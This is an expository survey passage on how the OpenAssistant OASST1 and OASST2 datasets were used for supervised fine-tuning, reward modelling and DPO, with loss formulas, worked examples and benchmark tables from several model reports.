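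The developers seem to have used much more than the top-ranked threads. Their 48,864 instructions are more than three times the number of ready trees. At least some of the data probably came from unfinished trees, because 197 of the instructions are in Galician, which has no messages in the ready file. For Catalan, the developers added 2,517 instructions from a separate dataset, OASST-CA, to the 750 they took from OASST2.

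In some replies, the assistant introduces itself as OpenAssistant. Salamandra's developers kept these conversations and added an instruction at the start of each one that gave the assistant that identity. They report that the trained model followed such instructions and did not otherwise claim to be OpenAssistant, but they give no figures. They did not train a version without OASST2, so its contribution to Salamandra's scores is unknown.

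*LLM-jp* (2024) describes a Japanese project to build open models. The first fine-tuned model in the report used OASST1, which the developers translated with DeepL. They chose it because it was widely used and had a suitable licence. A Japanese version of OASST2 existed by May 2024, when GENIAC Team Ozaki's *oasst2-33k-ja_reformatted* (2024) appeared on Hugging Face. Judging by its name, it has about 33,000 examples.

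Some later work does not make clear which release it used. *ReSURE* (2025), a study of training on long conversations, describes OpenAssistant as having 161,443 messages, the size of OASST1, but also lists its volume as 135,600, close to the size of OASST2's ready file. It argues that the dataset's overall quality suffers because the same question has replies of different quality. This is a fair concern for anyone who trains on every reply, but developers can avoid much of the problem by using the ranks. OASST1 remained in use after OASST2 appeared, and the developers of Apertus 1.5 were still working with a subset of it in 2026.

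None of these teams trained the same base model on both OASST1 and OASST2, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. OpenAssistant trained its models on successively newer exports, but it also changed the base models and the other training data. A useful comparison would involve training copies of the same base model on OASST1's ready trees, on all of OASST2's, and on a sample of OASST2's the size of OASST1. The third model would separate the effect of the newer conversations from the effect of having more of them.

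## Preference training on the rankings

Supervised fine-tuning uses OASST2's ranks only to choose which replies a model should imitate. Preference training also needs the weaker replies, because the model learns from the difference between a better reply and a worse one. Developers seem to have trained on OASST2's rankings in this way much less often than on its conversations, and most of the measurements come from OASST1.

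### How several orderings became one rank

Kilcher and colleagues merged the volunteers' orderings with a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that T. N. Tideman described in 1987.

For each pair of replies, the software counts how many volunteers ranked each one above the other. It then goes through the majority preferences from strongest to weakest, drawing an arrow from the winning reply to the losing one unless the arrow would complete a cycle. The reply with no arrow pointing to it gets rank 0. The software then removes that reply and repeats the step to find rank 1, and so on.

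Cycles can arise even when every volunteer's ordering is consistent. Suppose nine volunteers rank replies A, B and C. Four choose the order A, B, C, three choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B.

| Majority preference | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 7 to 2 | Kept |
| A over B | 6 to 3 | Kept |
| C over A | 5 to 4 | Dropped, because it would complete a cycle |

The merged order is A, B, C. Reply C comes last even though five of the nine volunteers preferred it to A, because the method discards the narrowest majority in the cycle.

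Most real cases were probably simpler, because under the settings in the OASST1 paper, three volunteers compared two replies and the merged rank was a majority vote. A cycle needs at least three replies, and with three volunteers, every majority in it would be 2 to 1. The outcome would then depend on how the software broke ties, which Kilcher and colleagues don't explain.

The merged rank also doesn't show how close the vote was. A reply that won 3 to 0 and a reply that won 2 to 1 both get rank 0, and the usual training methods treat the two cases alike.

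### From ranks to training losses

A message with K ranked replies gives K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, so two replies give one pair and four give six. The nine-message tree about keeping bread fresh has three sets of two replies, which give three pairs. One pair compares B1 with B2, which are in the branch that selecting only the top-ranked replies leaves out.

Developers don't have to use every pair. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), a study of how to choose pairs for DPO, selected seven model-written replies to each prompt, ranging from the lowest-scoring to the highest, and trained a separate model on each of the 21 kinds of pair they form. OASST2 leaves much less choice because most of its messages have only a few competing replies.

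To train a reward model, Kilcher and colleagues replaced the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs a single score. They trained it with a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences from 1952, which *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, still treats as the standard approach. For one message with K replies, the loss is:

loss(θ) = −[2 / (K(K−1))] × Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l)), summed over the message's pairs

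- x is the conversation up to the reply.
- y_w is the better reply in a pair, and y_l is the worse one.
- r_θ(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives reply y, and θ stands for the model's adjustable weights.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

If the better reply scores 2 and the worse one scores 1, the reward model gives the volunteers' choice a probability of σ(1), or 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between scores for replies to the same prompt, so replies to different prompts that both score 2 aren't necessarily equally good.

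Kilcher and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the reinforcement learning. They penalized the model at every token for drifting from the SFT model, partly to stop it from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

DPO combines these steps into one loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss(θ) = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The symbols x, y_w, y_l and σ mean the same as before, but θ now stands for the weights of the language model. The model in training gives reply y with probability π_θ(y | x), and a frozen copy of the model, normally the one from SFT, gives it with probability π_ref(y | x). The constant β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to that copy.

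At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.2 and training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.56. DPO therefore rewards change relative to the frozen copy, so the loss can fall even if the better reply remains less probable than the worse one.

Some developers change the formula used in preference training. In *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the probability of the whole text with the average probability of its tokens. They trained their model, partly on questions from OASST1, to rewrite people's questions, and used a reward model to decide which rewrites led to better answers.

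### What reinforcement learning did for OpenAssistant's model

Kilcher and colleagues published results for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model after SFT and for another after RLHF.

| Test | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Average on seven knowledge and reasoning tests | 68.03 | 68.51 |
| Vicuna Elo (a language model judges the replies) | 979 | 1068 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.20 | 0.15 |

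The only clear gain was in the Elo rating. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 89 points means the judge would prefer the RLHF model's reply about 63% of the time. The programming score fell by a quarter, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop is about eight problems. The other two scores barely changed.

Users also told the team that the RLHF models followed instructions more closely, but Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was smaller and less uniform than the one OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT. They suggest this may be partly because OpenAI's labellers ranked replies from the company's own SFT model, while OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly ranked replies written by other volunteers. The project used these rankings for the reward models because it was already collecting them for quality control.

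This explanation is plausible because, during reinforcement learning, the reward model scores text from a language model, which may make different mistakes from a person. A reward model trained on few examples of fluent text with invented facts, for example, may not learn to give such text low scores. Kilcher and colleagues presented the idea as a hypothesis and planned to test it by collecting rankings of their own models' replies. The project closed that October, apparently without publishing such a test.

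### Does it matter who wrote the replies?

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers similarly wanted their reward model to learn what people preferred among Llama 2-Chat's replies, not among those of any model. They started with open datasets while collecting their own comparisons, and kept some of the open data in the final mixture. This was a design decision rather than an experiment comparing the two kinds of data.

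At least one of OpenAssistant's reward models was trained on more than volunteers' replies. *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model* lists as training data the project's rankings up to 27 March 2023, in four languages, and five other datasets. These include a tenth of Anthropic's preference data and all the comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT, both of which contain model-written answers. The model card doesn't specify whether the team used this reward model for the LLaMA run. If it used a similar one, the contrast with InstructGPT was less sharp than the paper suggests.

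The most useful later evidence comes from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* paper, in which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on each of four preference datasets, starting from the same Llama 3 70B base model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two replies higher.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
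|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

Wang and colleagues cite the OASST1 paper for the Open Assistant data. OASST2 was already available, and its documentation links to the same paper, so the citation doesn't show which release they used.

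Open Assistant's human-written replies can't have been a decisive handicap, because it beat both Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the original HelpSteer, which used replies from language models. HelpSteer2 did much better, and about 94% of its replies were model-written, but it differed in many other ways. At least three paid annotators rated each of its replies on five qualities. NVIDIA and its contractor discarded about half the annotations, and a standard measure of annotators' agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.79 in the final data. Kilcher and colleagues give no comparable figure for their rankings.

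The reward model also learned from HelpSteer2, but by predicting the ratings themselves, so it could learn how good a reply was as well as which of two was better. Wang and colleagues credit this method with part of the result.

On hard chat, the reward model trained on Open Assistant scored 21 points below the one trained on HelpSteer2, and on safety it scored 17 points below. The two tied on ordinary chat and were within a point of each other on reasoning. The safety gap may reflect LAION's guidelines more than who wrote the replies. The guidelines told volunteers to warn people and to refuse only rarely, while RewardBench's safety tasks largely test whether a reward model prefers a refusal to a dangerous answer.

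In a smaller experiment, preferences learned from OASST1 transferred badly to RewardBench. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from two versions of Llama 3 8B and one of Mistral 7B. They used 6,567 English pairs from OASST1, each made up of the two most different replies to a message. All three models picked the better reply in about 66% of held-out OASST1 pairs, but on RewardBench they scored 46.9%, 50.9% and 41.2%, no better than guessing.

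Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute the low scores to small models and little training data. Model size can't be the whole reason, because Wang and colleagues list a reward model also trained on Open Assistant data that scored 70.0 with only 1.4 billion parameters. OpenAssistant often mixed in other preference data, which may have helped that model. When Lopez-Cardona's team gave the Mistral model predictions of how a reader's eyes would move over the text, its RewardBench score rose to as much as 60.5%.

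The same team trained and tested reward models on HelpSteer2, where they scored only 53% to 55%. HelpSteer2 isn't necessarily the worse dataset, because its replies came from fairly strong models and may have been harder to tell apart, while the team had deliberately chosen OASST1 replies that were far apart.

None of these experiments isolates the effect that Kilcher and colleagues proposed. They measure how well reward models rank the replies in fixed pairs, while the hypothesis is about what happens when a language model trains against the reward model's scores. A direct test would have the same volunteers rank human-written and model-written replies to the same prompts, then run RLHF once with each set of rankings.

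### H2O-Danube's last training stage

The clearest documented use of OASST2's own rankings is in a small chat model from the software company H2O.ai. Singer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024), in *H2O-Danube-1.8B Technical Report*, describe a model with 1.8 billion parameters that they turned into a chatbot in three stages:

1. They ran SFT on 157,000 examples from four sources: OpenOrca, MetaMathQA, UltraChat200k and OASST2.
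2. They ran DPO on three other preference datasets: UltraFeedback Binarized, Orca DPO Pairs and Distilabel Math Preference DPO. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, was 1e-5, and β was 0.2.
3. They ran DPO again on about 5,000 English pairs from OASST2, with similar settings but a lower learning rate of 3e-6. Each pair set the best-ranked reply against the worst-ranked one.

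OASST2 could have supplied more pairs than H2O.ai used. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found 8,143 English pairs in the smaller OASST1, including those they set aside for testing. H2O.ai's total is close to the number of top-ranked English conversations that another developer extracted from OASST2 (5,419), so H2O.ai may have taken one pair from each tree.

Singer and colleagues tested the finished model on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores replies to two-turn conversations out of 10. They left out the coding questions because they hadn't designed the model for programming.

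| Model | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| H2O-Danube-1.8B-Chat | 6.41 | 4.63 |
| Stablelm-2-Zephyr-1.6B | 6.41 | 5.79 |
| Qwen-1.8B-Chat | 5.66 | 4.64 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | 5.11 | 3.70 |

Danube tied for first place on the opening question but was more than a point behind Stablelm on the follow-up. Its writing score fell from 9.35 to 3.10 between the two turns. Singer and colleagues said they wanted to add more multi-turn conversations to their preference data. OASST2 already has many ranked replies to follow-up questions, so they may have used mainly the replies to opening prompts.

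The scores don't show what the OASST2 stage contributed, because the report gives no result for a model trained without it. The report mentions releasing only the SFT model and the final model. Comparing those two would measure the combined effect of both DPO stages, so an outsider would need the model from between the stages to isolate the effect of OASST2.

The successor, H2O-Danube2, followed the same general approach to chat training and averaged 5.79 on the full MT-Bench. That score can't substitute for the missing result, because the developers also trained the base model on two trillion more tokens and the full test includes coding.

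### Why Poro's preference result is not about OASST2's ranks

In the Finnish experiment with Poro 34B, Zosa and colleagues used OASST2 conversations for SFT but not for preference training. The pairs for DPO came from HelpSteer2, so nearly all the competing replies were model-written. The researchers turned HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores into 7,221 English pairs and translated them with Poro, which left 6,037 Finnish pairs after cleaning.

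They started from the SFT model trained on all the English and Finnish conversations and tested it again on IFEval, the set of instructions that a program can check.

| Preference data | English accuracy | Finnish accuracy | Replies in Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 39.97% | 34.48% | 95.68% |
| English pairs | 43.55% | 36.65% | 94.70% |
| Finnish pairs | 41.76% | 36.01% | 95.49% |
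| Both | 44.69% | 37.80% | 95.49% |

DPO raised accuracy in both languages, whether the team used English pairs, Finnish pairs or both. With both, the English gain was 4.7 points, more than the 3.6-point spread among the SFT runs that had identical English data. The Finnish gain was 3.3 points and is less certain. English pairs helped Finnish slightly more than Finnish pairs did, but the difference is too small to mean much, and there were more English pairs.

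Zosa and colleagues say they first chose HelpSteer2 because its licence allowed commercial use. OASST2's licence also allows it, so licensing doesn't explain why they didn't use OASST2's rankings when they were already using the dataset. The practical reason may have been that the curated version they had downloaded contained only top-ranked conversations. They didn't run DPO on OASST2's pairs, so the experiment can't show whether those would have worked as well.

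OpenAssistant's volunteers may still have had a small, indirect influence on Poro's preference data. About 29% of HelpSteer2's samples have multi-turn prompts. Wang and colleagues filled in the assistant's earlier replies in these prompts with a model they had fine-tuned on Open Assistant and HH-RLHF conversations.

### OASST2 in later preference research

Reward models trained on OASST2's rankings are hard to find. OpenAssistant's own reward models from 2023 still circulate, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists two of them. One is the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose training data ended more than seven months before the last messages in OASST2.

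OASST2 is also missing from *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), a large comparison of preference datasets by Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues. They tested five open DPO datasets, chosen because they appeared often in research papers and on dataset sites: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. The omission suggests that OASST2 was not a common choice for DPO by then, but it is not evidence about the quality of the rankings.

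Djuhera and colleagues also checked each pair with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, the model's scores matched the recorded preference only 70% to 80% of the time. Where they differed, either the model or the recorded preference could be wrong. The team used this check and ratings of the prompts to build a smaller mixture, which outperformed the best of the five original datasets on key tests. Anyone could apply the same check to OASST2's English pairs and compare the disagreements with the volunteers' quality labels, which most preference datasets don't have.
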